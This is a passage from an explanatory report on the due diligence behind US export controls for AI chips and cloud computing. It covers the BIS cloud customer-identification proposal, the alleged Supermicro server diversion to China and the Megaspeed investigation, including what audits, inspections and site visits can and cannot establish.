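A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks if it had a good programme for detecting and stopping abuse. Commerce would consider how well the provider spotted warning signs, supervised its resellers and cooperated with the police, and whether it had joined an industry group that shared information about threats. Commerce could also exempt a particular foreign reseller, and it could revoke an exemption at any time. An exempt provider would in effect watch what accounts did instead of verifying who held them. That may be a sensible substitute when the concern is hackers, whose attacks leave traces, but it is a poor one for export controls, because a prohibited company's training run can look exactly like a permitted company's.

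The exemption did not cover training runs. Providers would still have to report any deal that could let a foreign person train a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would name the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the dates, the type of chip and the security measures protecting the finished model. Foreign resellers would have to report to their US provider, which would pass the information on. BIS left the technical definition of such a model for later, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that without narrow technical limits the definition might include any sufficiently large model.

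In one of BIS's examples, a US company trains a model for a foreign customer on machines it keeps in another firm's building. The US company, not the other firm, has to report the training run. BIS put the duty on the firm that dealt with the customer, which seems right.

### Who could rely on whom

The proposal allowed two kinds of reliance. One let a US reseller adopt its provider's identification programme by agreement, which would save a small firm the work of designing one. The reseller would still have to identify its own customers and would be responsible for its own mistakes.

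Under the proposal, a US provider would rely on its foreign resellers' customer checks. It would not have to repeat them, and might never learn the customers' names. Akin's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule* (2024) concluded that US providers would be responsible for ensuring that their foreign resellers complied. This responsibility covered the reseller's programme for checking customers, which is narrower than responsibility for every customer. A provider would be in breach if it kept selling to a reseller with no working programme, but nothing in the proposal clearly made it liable if an impostor got past a proper one.

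It is less clear what would have happened to a provider that had been deceived about a reseller's programme. The list of violations included continuing to deal with a reseller that failed to implement a programme, and it did not mention what the provider knew. BIS thought unintentional violations were more likely to bring civil penalties than criminal ones. A civil penalty could reach $250,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. The maximum penalty for wilful violations was a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

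US banks may rely on another institution's customer checks only if that institution has a federal regulator. Foreign cloud resellers had no such regulator, and BIS did not know how many existed because providers treated the number as a business secret. The US provider would have had to supervise the reseller itself, mainly by threatening to close its account. But the proposal did not require the provider to test a sample of the reseller's customer files, and BIS was still asking whether to make providers commission audits of their own programmes. A provider could have met many of its duties by collecting documents, and a reseller that wrote a good programme and then ignored it might have gone unnoticed for years.

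### Cost, privacy and ways around the rule

BIS had already heard many of the objections. It received 21 comments on an advance notice in 2021, and answered them in the proposal.

Most commenters who discussed cost expected it to be substantial. BIS estimated the total at between about $271,000 and $172 million a year. The range is so wide mainly because BIS did not know whether the rule would affect 25 firms or 1,837. The higher number includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't sell cloud services. BIS also assumed that an employee could check a new customer in 20 minutes, at a cost of $39, and that each firm would have 100 to 1,000 new customers a year. Even 1,000 looks far too low for the giant cloud companies. A company that opened a million foreign accounts in a year would spend $39 million on these checks alone. Egan and Heim's threshold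 would avoid most of this expense, but it would also let through purchases as small as Shenzhen University's.

Commenters worried that the proposed rule might conflict with European and Californian data protection law. BIS replied that it had tried to stay within the exemptions in those laws, and it dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers. The rule would also have barred providers from sharing identity records with third parties unless doing so was lawful. This is a reasonable protection for customers, but it could discourage a provider from showing its files to a chip seller that wanted to rely on them.

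Some commenters thought the identity checks would fail because skilled attackers know how to get past them. Egan and Heim accepted that shell companies would remain a problem. They suggested that government investigators make spot checks, which is feasible if only a few dozen customers are above the threshold, but not for millions of small accounts.

Commenters also worried that BIS's proposed power to ban cloud accounts for particular people or whole countries would push customers to foreign clouds. BIS answered that it would weigh the competitive harm to US providers before using the power. Heim and Egan similarly expected a complete ban on Chinese cloud access to push demand towards less regulated countries. They preferred to bar only Entity List companies from above-threshold computing, and to persuade other governments to adopt the same checks. The proposed rule did not cover a foreign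 cloud that had bought its own Nvidia chips unless it operated in the United States or resold a US provider's service.

The hardest objection to answer is that a customer can split its work among providers. When banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, customers similarly broke large sums into smaller ones. If a developer divides a training run among three providers, each sees a third of the total, which is too little to set off even the 50% alert. Egan and Heim replied that developers prefer one large cluster, because the chips have to exchange data quickly, and that orders of this size usually go through a sales team. Their argument is good for a single huge training run but weaker for many smaller jobs, which a customer could run separately. Renting computing power for them might also free the customer's own chips at home for training.

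For those cases, Heim and Egan wanted Commerce to collect figures every six months on how much computing each region was buying, and providers to compare customers who were approaching the threshold. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, would let two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. Competition law might prevent such comparisons, so Heim and Egan asked the government for guidance. But the technique can only match names that both providers hold. If a customer buys through a different reseller at each provider, its name will be on both lists only if both resellers have identified it correctly and passed the name on.

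### Where the proposal stands

On 20 January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its instructions for the training-run reports and the foreign resellers' identity checks. Trump's own 2021 order appears to remain in force. A presidential notice of March 2026, available from GovInfo, cites it among the measures against foreign cyberattacks and lists only the Biden order as revoked. BIS could therefore probably still finish the basic identification programme. It might also restore some of the reseller duties, because the 2021 order also mentions people who sublease cloud services.

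There is little sign that the Commerce Department intends to finalise the proposed rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policy, listed the proposal as unfinished based on a March 2025 copy, and no final rule appears to have followed. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has since turned to export controls, with its November 2026 rule on remote access through data centres. It did so even though, as WilmerHale recounts, it had earlier backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill it apparently supported because it thought it needed new powers from Congress.

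Companies that resell access to AI models create the same problem for model developers. A developer can see the questions its users ask, which a cloud provider renting out bare machines usually cannot, but it may still not know who is asking. In February 2026 Anthropic, which does not sell its Claude models in China, accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. It alleged that resellers had supplied the access and that one reseller network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once, so closing a single account would have achieved little. Illicitly resold access also helps ordinary criminals. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks that used AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking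 rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that some of the attackers used models through such resellers, while others ran cheap open models that need no account.

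## Supermicro: company audits and a government inspection that missed a diversion

Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia chips, had a customer in Southeast Asia large enough to justify a thorough investigation. Supermicro's compliance staff held up shipments to the customer and audited it twice, and BIS sent an officer to inspect the goods. US prosecutors allege that the servers went to China anyway, with the help of one of Supermicro's founders.

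### The charges

In March 2026, the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced charges against three men accused of conspiring to send servers to China without a licence (*Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*). Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Supermicro in 1993, sat on its board and was its senior vice president of business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer".

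Prosecutors allege that the three worked with executives of the Southeast Asian company, which ordered the servers as if for its own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth in total in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, but the announcement gives no total for what reached China. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers*, quotes messages from the indictment in which Liaw urged the buyer to hurry because new export restrictions would start on 13 May.

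Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that Sun made a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and faces trial in 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Supermicro is not a defendant. Sun's plea is strong evidence that a diversion took place, but it does not prove what Liaw knew or did.

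Prosecutors have not named the buyer. Bloomberg's *US Said to Suspect Nvidia Chips Smuggled to Alibaba Via Thailand* (2026) used unnamed sources to identify it as a Bangkok company with a key part in Thailand's national AI effort, and reported that the Chinese technology group Alibaba was one of several suspected end customers. Alibaba denied any business relationship with Supermicro or the Thai company, in a statement quoted by Wccftech. If Bloomberg is right about the buyer, anyone checking its identity would have found a real company with an obvious reason to want AI servers.

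### The certificate and the lease

Before Supermicro approved an order, its compliance staff needed to know who would use the servers. Prosecutors allege that the defendants and the buyer's executives gave them false records naming the buyer as the end user. Requiring such records gives prosecutors evidence if they turn out to be false, and that risk may deter some buyers, but the seller is still relying on the word of people who want the sale.

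According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, Chang allegedly helped to produce false lease agreements suggesting that the buyer had enough data-centre capacity for everything it was buying. A lease looks convincing because a landlord has signed it too and the seller can compare the space with the size of the order.

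A rough calculation indicates how much capacity that would have been. Another order for Supermicro servers, discussed below, works out at about $266,000 a machine. At that price $2.5 billion buys some 9,400 servers, and if each draws about 10 kilowatts they need

9,400 × 10 kW = 94 megawatts,

before any cooling. The actual mix of servers was different, so the true figure could be well above or below this. It would still be several times the 10 megawatts at which BIS, from May 2025, wanted sellers to look harder at a data centre.

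A seller can confirm something that big without the buyer's help by asking the landlord or the electricity supplier, using contact details it has found itself. Their answers would not prove that the servers were going there, but a 94-megawatt power connection would be much harder for a buyer to invent than a lease.

### Who audited the buyer

The buyer's purchases grew very fast. It was Supermicro's 11th-largest customer in the financial year that ended in June 2024, with $99.7 million of purchases, so about $2.4 billion of the $2.5 billion came in the next eighteen months. The Wire China puts the buyer's share of Supermicro's revenue in 2024 and 2025 at 5%.

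Supermicro's compliance team responded to this growth by putting holds on shipments and starting audits. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang then took steps to get the holds lifted and to undermine the audits.

The first audit took place in late 2024. Gerut reports an allegation that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, a Supermicro employee, and worked with the buyer's executives to manage what the auditors could see. An audit is supposed to replace the buyer's word with the observations of someone who has no stake in the sale. If the allegation is true, a manager who wanted the sale chose the auditor.

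The second audit, in August 2025, was meant to be more rigorous. Sun told Liaw afterwards that it had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. Prosecutors allege that these were not the units Supermicro had sold, which were already in China. *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell, 2026) reports the allegation that one auditor never saw the units on display, but was elsewhere enjoying entertainment at the buyer's expense and received photographs and videos from Sun. According to the indictment, Liaw was placing new orders within days.

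The auditors should perhaps have worried more about the servers being in warehouses. The buyer had claimed to be the end user and to have a data centre ready, yet more than two thousand expensive machines were sitting unused. AI servers lose value quickly as better chips come out. If $510 million of them lose 25% of their value a year (an invented rate), each month in storage costs the owner more than $10 million. There can be innocent reasons for the delay, since data centres often open late, but an auditor who only counts boxes against a delivery list would have no reason to ask why the servers are unused.

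If the allegations are true, these checks had two flaws, and fixing one would not have fixed the other. The certificate, the lease and the pictures all came from the buyer or its helpers, so even an honest and careful auditor could have approved the account based on them. The sales side could also influence who did the auditing, so even independent evidence might have gone to someone inclined to overlook it.

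The obvious remedy for the second problem is to stop sales staff from choosing the auditor, although an outside auditor who hopes for more work from the same client also has a reason to be friendly, as the Gujarat experiment found. Supermicro had a further difficulty, because a compliance officer who thinks a senior manager is interfering would normally go to the board, and Liaw was a board member.

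### The government inspection

In December 2025 BIS carried out a post-shipment verification, in which an officer visits a buyer to check whether the goods are at the location listed in the exporter's papers. Unlike Supermicro's auditors, the officer had no connection with the sale. But the officer still had to inspect what the buyer presented, in a warehouse the buyer rented, and prosecutors allege that these were again not the goods sold. Sun allegedly also made false statements to the officer.

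It is not certain that BIS was deceived at the inspection. The US Attorney's Office describes "an attempt to pass" the inspection but does not disclose what the officer concluded. Investigators later obtained surveillance recordings of the preparations, and the indictment came about three months after the visit. Supermicro's chief executive, however, has written that the scheme deceived federal authorities as well as the company.

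Either way, the officer arrived about seven months after the spring shipments, too late to stop them. The preparations also began before the visit, so those involved evidently knew it was coming. That advance warning makes passing the inspection much weaker evidence of compliance.

Suppose that one in ten buyers of this kind is diverting servers, and that an honest buyer passes an inspection 98% of the time (all the numbers here are invented). If a diverting buyer with time to prepare passes 90% of the time, then among buyers who pass, the share who are diverting is

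(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.98) = 9.3%.

The inspection has lowered the risk only from 10% to 9.3%. If a diverting buyer can't prepare and passes only 20% of the time, the risk falls to 2.2%. A firm told that a buyer "passed a government inspection" therefore needs to know how much warning the buyer had, and whether the officer could identify individual machines by a means the buyer did not control. Nvidia's visits to the sites of Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, raise similar questions.

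### An order that failed and an older conviction

Less than a week after the New York announcement, the US Attorney's Office for the Northern District of Georgia announced another case. In *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*, prosecutors allege that three men tried to buy servers for China in the names of Thai companies. One of them, Tommy Shad English, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million in October 2023. He signed a certification that they were not destined for China, and paid more than $20 million of that in January 2024.

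Prosecutors did not name the seller. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* concluded that it was probably Supermicro, because a purchase order in the court papers lists a Supermicro model. The purchase order covers 232 servers for $61.8 million, so it may be only part of the order that prosecutors describe.

In this case, the checks stopped the order. While preparing for a compliance review, English asked the seller to add his two associates to an email thread. The seller replied that one associate's company was in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was on the thread. The chip maker, which CRN identifies as Nvidia, then tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. Its employees voiced suspicions about the sale, and the seller put the order on hold and refunded the money. A second order, in the name of another Thai company, also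 failed. Nvidia told CRN that the complaint "shows that our due diligence process works well", a claim that is well supported for this order.

The certificate was as useless here as in the New York case. The seller became suspicious because of who was on an email, a detail English had not offered as evidence. Nvidia's staff looked for the end user instead of accepting the seller's paperwork, so theirs was a separate check, with its own errors rather than the seller's. CRN reports that the criminal investigation began separately, with an anonymous email to BIS in early 2024 from someone who had screenshots of the men's correspondence.

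The charges remain allegations. English wrote to the others that he wanted written assurance that nothing illegal was happening. That request could help his defence, but a partner's written promise does not protect someone who has "knowledge" in the EAR's broad sense.

In the older case, Supermicro itself pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai on six occasions between 2001 and 2003. It paid about $455,000 in fines and settlements to three government departments. BIS alleged that a senior director of strategic sales knew, or had reason to know, about the embargo. Gerut does not say who alerted the authorities, but the Treasury noted that Supermicro had not voluntarily disclosed the violation to it. None of the founders faced charges, and the company set up an export control programme before it was charged.

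In the $2.5 billion case, Supermicro's own compliance team raised the first known doubts. Prosecutors named no informant in their announcement, so it is unclear whether those doubts reached the government or whether someone else alerted it. The contrast with the Thai order suggests that a compliance team can notice a strange customer, but that keeping a hold in place is harder when a senior colleague wants it lifted. Two cases are weak evidence for this, and the buyers in the Thai case may simply have been clumsier.

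### What a firm that trusted the approval would have trusted

Another firm dealing with the same buyer in the autumn of 2025 might have known that Supermicro had approved it. The file would have looked thorough, with an end-user statement, a lease and two completed audits. If each of these missed 20% of prohibited buyers, and their errors were independent, only 0.16% of prohibited buyers would get past all four. But the same small group of people had allegedly shaped all four, so the last three added little to the first.

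The firm might also have been reassured by a clean review of Supermicro itself. EY resigned as the company's auditor in October 2024, writing that it could no longer rely on what management told it. In *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China* (2026), Gerut describes the board's investigation that year, in which a newly appointed director examined 11 export transactions that EY had noted. The director saw no evidence that anyone at the company had tried to get round export controls, and found the compliance programme reasonable. The alleged diversion was already under way. Her finding may have been correct for the 11 transactions, but a reader could easily have taken it as an assurance about all the others.

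The harm to the firm would depend on its role. A distributor that sold the buyer more servers, relying on Supermicro's approval, would have repeated Supermicro's mistake and had to explain to BIS why it missed the same warning signs. A lender that accepted the servers as security for a loan would have had a claim on machines in another country, possibly held by a company it had never heard of. A lender has an unusually good reason to pay for its own inspection, and enough power over the borrower to insist on a surprise visit.

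A cloud customer renting servers from this buyer would probably have been the first to discover that they were missing, because it would have tried to run software on them and failed. Successfully running software is much stronger evidence than a photograph, but it shows only that some working machine exists, not where it is or whether the owner obtained it lawfully.

All three could have asked Supermicro who chose the auditor, whether the auditor had personally seen the goods, and which documents came from someone other than the buyer. Supermicro's approval did not include the answers. A compliance officer might have been reluctant to share them with an outsider, or might not have known that the choice of auditor was compromised. In either case, the firm should have treated the approval as evidence of little more than Supermicro's willingness to sell.

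The failure also hurt Supermicro's shareholders, whose shares lost a third of their value in a day after the arrests. In October 2026, a shareholder sued the company's directors and officers, accusing them of enabling the scheme (Lotshaw, 2026, *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions*). Neither the fall in share price nor the lawsuit would repay a lender or distributor that had trusted the approval, unless it had a contract with Supermicro that promised something about the buyer.

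### Supermicro's answer

Supermicro says it was a victim. In a March letter (Supermicro, 2026), chief executive Charles Liang wrote that the individuals' schemes had deceived federal authorities and the company's compliance team. The company maintains that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that its compliance programme is robust. It cut ties with all three men and appointed a new acting chief compliance officer. In August, an investigation led by its board found no evidence that current senior managers had known about the alleged conduct, Gerut (2026) reports in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*.

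That finding deserves some weight because independent directors ran the investigation with an outside law firm and forensic accountants. But it covers only what current managers knew. It doesn't cover Liaw, who had already left, or whether the controls were good enough. Prosecutors have also sent Supermicro a grand jury subpoena about its compliance programme and internal controls, according to UA.News' *Supermicro appoints Mark Long as CFO*. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry, which is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases, complained in November that the company had given only limited cooperation. Supermicro disputes this, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

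Supermicro's defenders could fairly add that hardly any company has controls that would stop a co-founder. Companies design customer checks to catch dishonest customers, few of whom have an ally on the seller's board. On this view, the case is too unusual to teach much to a firm that relies on a server maker's approval of an ordinary buyer. The Thai order supports this argument, because no insider was alleged to be involved and the sale collapsed after the seller's staff asked the right question.

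Insider fraud is probably rare as a share of customers but looks much less rare as a share of chips. This buyer accounted for about 5% of Supermicro's revenue over two years, and the alleged diversions through Supermicro and Megaspeed make up nearly 90% of the total in Epoch AI's database. An insider is most useful to a smuggler on orders too large to escape the compliance team's attention, and sales staff also have the most to gain from those orders. So a server maker's approval may be rather poor evidence about a customer who buys several thousand servers, though it may be quite good evidence about one who buys twenty.

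## Megaspeed: partner status and site visits as evidence

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, became Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia in less than three years. It describes itself as an Nvidia Cloud Partner, and Nvidia's staff have visited its data centres. A supplier or lender that wanted to rely on another firm's checks of Megaspeed would have found few firms better informed than Nvidia. US authorities nevertheless suspect that Megaspeed sent some of its chips to China. They have not charged the company, which denies wrongdoing.

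### From a games company to a cloud company

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and changed its name in March 2023, according to company filings cited in Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026). Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reports that it grew out of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing firm with state investors. Its assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. New York Times reporters visited its Singapore office on a weekday in 2025 and found two employees, according to *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*. Most of the company's operations are in Malaysia, which makes the small staff in Singapore less surprising.

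In December 2025 Bloomberg used customs records to calculate that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware since 2023, containing 136,000 chips, according to a summary titled *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*. Megaspeed rented much of this capacity to Alibaba, which export rules mostly allowed at the time.

US investigators want to know whether Megaspeed moved chips to China without a licence, and whether it is really a Chinese company despite being registered in Singapore. Either would break the rules. Visiting a data centre can help establish where the chips are, but hardly helps establish who owns the company. Nvidia told Bloomberg that Megaspeed had no Chinese shareholders. C4ADS looked beyond the immediate shareholders and described a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

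### What the partner title is worth

Nvidia's partner network is a sales programme for firms that sell or rent out its products. The title of Cloud Partner indicates that a company offers computing power on Nvidia systems and has a working relationship with Nvidia. The title is not a government approval, does not show who rents the machines, and does not relieve another seller of any duty under the EAR.

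Megaspeed used its relationship with Alibaba to obtain partner status, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Business Times' *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal*. If so, the relationship should have reassured a lender, because a huge customer waiting to rent the machines is good news about the borrower's income. But because that customer was Chinese, an exporter should have asked where the machines would be and who controlled the company buying them.

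A company can also keep using the partner title after Nvidia stops selling to it. Khaleej Times reported that Megaspeed still called itself an Nvidia Cloud Partner on its website in mid-November 2026, although Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025. It is unclear whether Nvidia ever withdrew the title. A firm that finds such a claim on a customer's website should at least ask Nvidia whether it is current.

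### What the visits found

The US Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. That September, a BIS official visited a Megaspeed data centre in Malaysia and saw Nvidia equipment still in its boxes, according to *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic summary of the New York Times investigation. Officials worried that someone might ship the boxes elsewhere after the inspection. They had no conclusive evidence that any chips had gone to China, but passed their concerns to Nvidia and to the Singaporean and Malaysian authorities.

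MeriTalk reports what happened next, citing a joint statement that the Commerce and Justice departments published on 17 November 2026. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June US agents and Singaporean authorities carried out an on-site check and interviewed Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list the same month. The Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation.

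Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive (and no relation of Alice Huang), told the Senate Banking Committee in December 2026 why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. He testified that Nvidia's teams had found no evidence of diversion at the Malaysian data centres, but that some of the equipment was in boxes awaiting installation. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, halted shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let the team inspect some of the boxes, according to IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks*.

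Nvidia was much more reassuring in public. In October 2025 it said its site visits had found a small commercial cloud. In November it said the visits had confirmed that Megaspeed's chips were "where they are supposed to be". In December it said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips and would visit again.

Some of this can be reconciled. A team that sees closed boxes can truthfully report that it found no evidence of diversion, and a lawyer can still decide that a customer who keeps boxes closed is too risky. Nvidia may also have seen inside the boxes on a later visit. "Small" is hard to reconcile with $3 billion of assets, unless the visitors meant only the machines they saw running. But Nvidia's October statement vouched for the customer without mentioning that Nvidia had cut it off in June. Readers would reasonably have assumed that Nvidia was still willing to sell to it.

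Nvidia's position had weakened by the time of the Senate hearing. Huang testified that Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, but was investigating whether Megaspeed or its affiliates had, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

### Imports against installed chips

Bloomberg compared Megaspeed's imports with what Nvidia's teams had seen on their visits. More than half of the imported hardware by value was from Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest chip line. If the same share holds for the number of chips, Megaspeed had imported at least 68,000 Blackwell chips. According to inventory details that US officials received, Nvidia's teams had seen only a few thousand of these in the data centres. If "a few thousand" means 5,000, that is about 7% of 68,000.

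The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show that the other 93% went to China. The customs records came from Malaysia and Indonesia, and an import record shows only that a shipment arrived. Some of the chips may have arrived after the visits. Nvidia had also inspected separate warehouses, and an Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the hardware there had not gone to China, but would not say whether the warehouse totals accounted for the difference. Megaspeed also had an innocent reason to store machines. It made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a new US permit system for the region was due to start, and a company that buys ahead of a deadline may well have to wait for buildings and power.

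What a visit can establish depends on where the visitor starts. Someone who walks through a hall and counts machines learns that those machines were there that day. To learn about missing machines, the visitor has to start from a list of everything the customer bought, choose serial numbers from it at random, and ask to see those particular machines. The sample can be quite small. If 10% of the machines on the list are gone, the chance that a random sample of 30 includes at least one of them is

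1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%.

If the 30 machines were instead chosen from those in the hall, the visitor would have no chance of noticing the loss. The calculation also assumes that the visitor may open any box and read the serial number inside, so Megaspeed's apparent reluctance to allow this mattered a good deal.

Nvidia may have had trouble compiling a complete list because it sells mostly through other firms. Megaspeed bought most of its early servers from Aivres, the US arm of a Chinese company under US sanctions. An accurate list would have needed the records of every server maker and distributor that supplied Megaspeed.

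Even a perfect count would not identify the users. For that, a visitor would need customer contracts and access records.

Bloomberg showed in November 2026 that an outsider can use a serial number to identify the maker of a rack of AI chips. It found the number in a Chinese bank's filing, where a company had offered a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre with links to Alice Huang as security for a loan. A public warranty database showed that the Taiwanese firm Gigabyte had made the rack, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Gigabyte declined to say who had bought it, citing company policy, so it remains unclear how the rack reached Shanghai or whether Megaspeed ever owned it.

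### Seventeen months on a private list

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its no-sell list in June 2025, and the US government put it on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. A supplier who searched the Entity List between those dates would not have found Megaspeed there.

| Date | Event | When an outsider could have learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledges equipment to an Alibaba company | Before the blacklisting, from corporate records |
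| September 2024 | BIS official sees boxed equipment in Malaysia | October 2025, from the press |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed | November 2026 |
| October 2025 | Singapore police confirm that they are investigating | Immediately |
| October 2025 to February 2026 | More Nvidia hardware reaches the Malaysian subsidiary | Partly in December 2025, from customs records |
| November 2026 | Entity List | Immediately |

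**Suppliers.** From October 2025, a server maker or distributor had a police investigation and a newspaper report to consider, which a cautious firm would treat as a red flag. The supplier would naturally have looked for an explanation, and Nvidia's public statements seemed to provide one. It would then have relied on the reassuring part of Nvidia's assessment without knowing about the rest.

Something like this may have happened with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, which received more than $800 million worth of Nvidia hardware between October 2025 and February 2026, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm on its own block*. Nvidia has not explained why the shipments continued. The sellers may not have known about the list, Nvidia may have applied it only to its own sales, or the orders may have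 been old. Nvidia could evidently have done more. In November 2026 Dell, Supermicro and other manufacturing partners told clients in four Southeast Asian countries that Nvidia was blocking shipment of their server orders, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *NVIDIA reportedly halts AI chip shipments to Southeast Asia*.

Corporate records were more useful to lenders than to anyone else. In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment and other assets to Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company owned by Alibaba. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (2026) found the pledge still active in November 2026. A lender who searched those records would have learned that a Chinese group might have a prior claim on the machines. Culper Research, a US short-seller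 that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, drew attention to the Alibaba link in May 2026.

Cloud customers worried instead that the machines they rented might suddenly become unavailable. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* reports that after the blacklisting, Malaysia announced it would tell its data centres not to host or serve any of the listed firms. A customer that had known about the no-sell listing a year earlier could have moved its work in time.

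Nvidia had understandable reasons to keep the list private. A public accusation could have brought a lawsuit or alerted the people under investigation, and it would have hurt any buyer Nvidia had dropped by mistake. These reasons don't explain the public reassurance, since Nvidia could have declined to comment on a particular customer. It could also have told its server makers in confidence that it would not support further orders.

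Another firm could have overcome some of this secrecy by asking Megaspeed for a recent letter from Nvidia confirming that Megaspeed was still eligible to buy. An honest customer in good standing could probably get one. If Megaspeed had failed to produce the letter, the firm would have learned more from that than from the partner title.

### How independent Nvidia's checks were

Nvidia had an interest in the result of its own visits to Megaspeed's sites. It earned money from Megaspeed's purchases, and a finding of large-scale smuggling would have strengthened the case for export controls that Nvidia opposed.

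The no-sell decision is evidence that Nvidia's lawyers could act against a customer the chief executive favoured. Huang said he learned of it only "sometime later", according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. If that is correct, his general counsel made the decision without him, and he may not have known about it when he told Bloomberg in November 2025 that there was "no diversion". The New York Times reported that his diary for July 2025, a month after the block, included a dinner with Megaspeed executives, though it is unclear whether he went.

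The newspaper also found that only about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that members of Congress who questioned Teter in private said afterwards that he had contradicted Huang and left them doubting the rigour of Nvidia's compliance. Huang resigned on 12 November, and the board set up a committee to oversee export compliance before reinstating him on 23 November. Nvidia has since announced that it will appoint a chief compliance officer and require foreign buyers to run software that reports where their servers are.

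Although an outsider could not have known about the relationship in 2025, they could have known that Nvidia was inspecting its own customer and asked whether anyone without a stake in the sales had seen the results.

### The blacklisting and the objections to it

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List because it saw a "significant risk" that they were or could become involved in diverting advanced chips. This finding of risk is easier to support than a finding that they had broken the law. BIS will normally refuse licences to supply them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and members of both parties in Congress had complained that the Commerce Department took too long.

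Megaspeed says that its business is lawful and complies with US export controls, and that Alice Huang left in August 2025. It has hired a US law firm to verify its export compliance. MSFusion, one of the other listed companies, denied having any equity links with Megaspeed, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary as widening chip curbs threaten*. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts list MSFusion as a subsidiary, but its ownership may have changed since.

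Alibaba called the listing of Apex "erroneous", saying Apex "has never diverted advanced computing chips subject to US export restrictions", and promised to seek all legal remedies. BIS has not published evidence that Apex diverted chips. Apex had paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia, and a person familiar with the deal told Reuters that such prepayments are common. Apex's prepayment also gives Megaspeed a plausible reason to have imported so many chips, since it would have needed them in the region to serve Apex.

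Reuters later reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, covering $13.3 billion of Nvidia hardware. The approvals include a $2.12 billion deposit from Apex for 615 computing systems, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. The records do not identify the end users or show any hardware reaching China. A supplier who had read all 110 would have learned that Alibaba was paying for much of the computing power, but not where the chips were.

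## Aivres, RiCloud and INF Tech: finding out who owns and who uses

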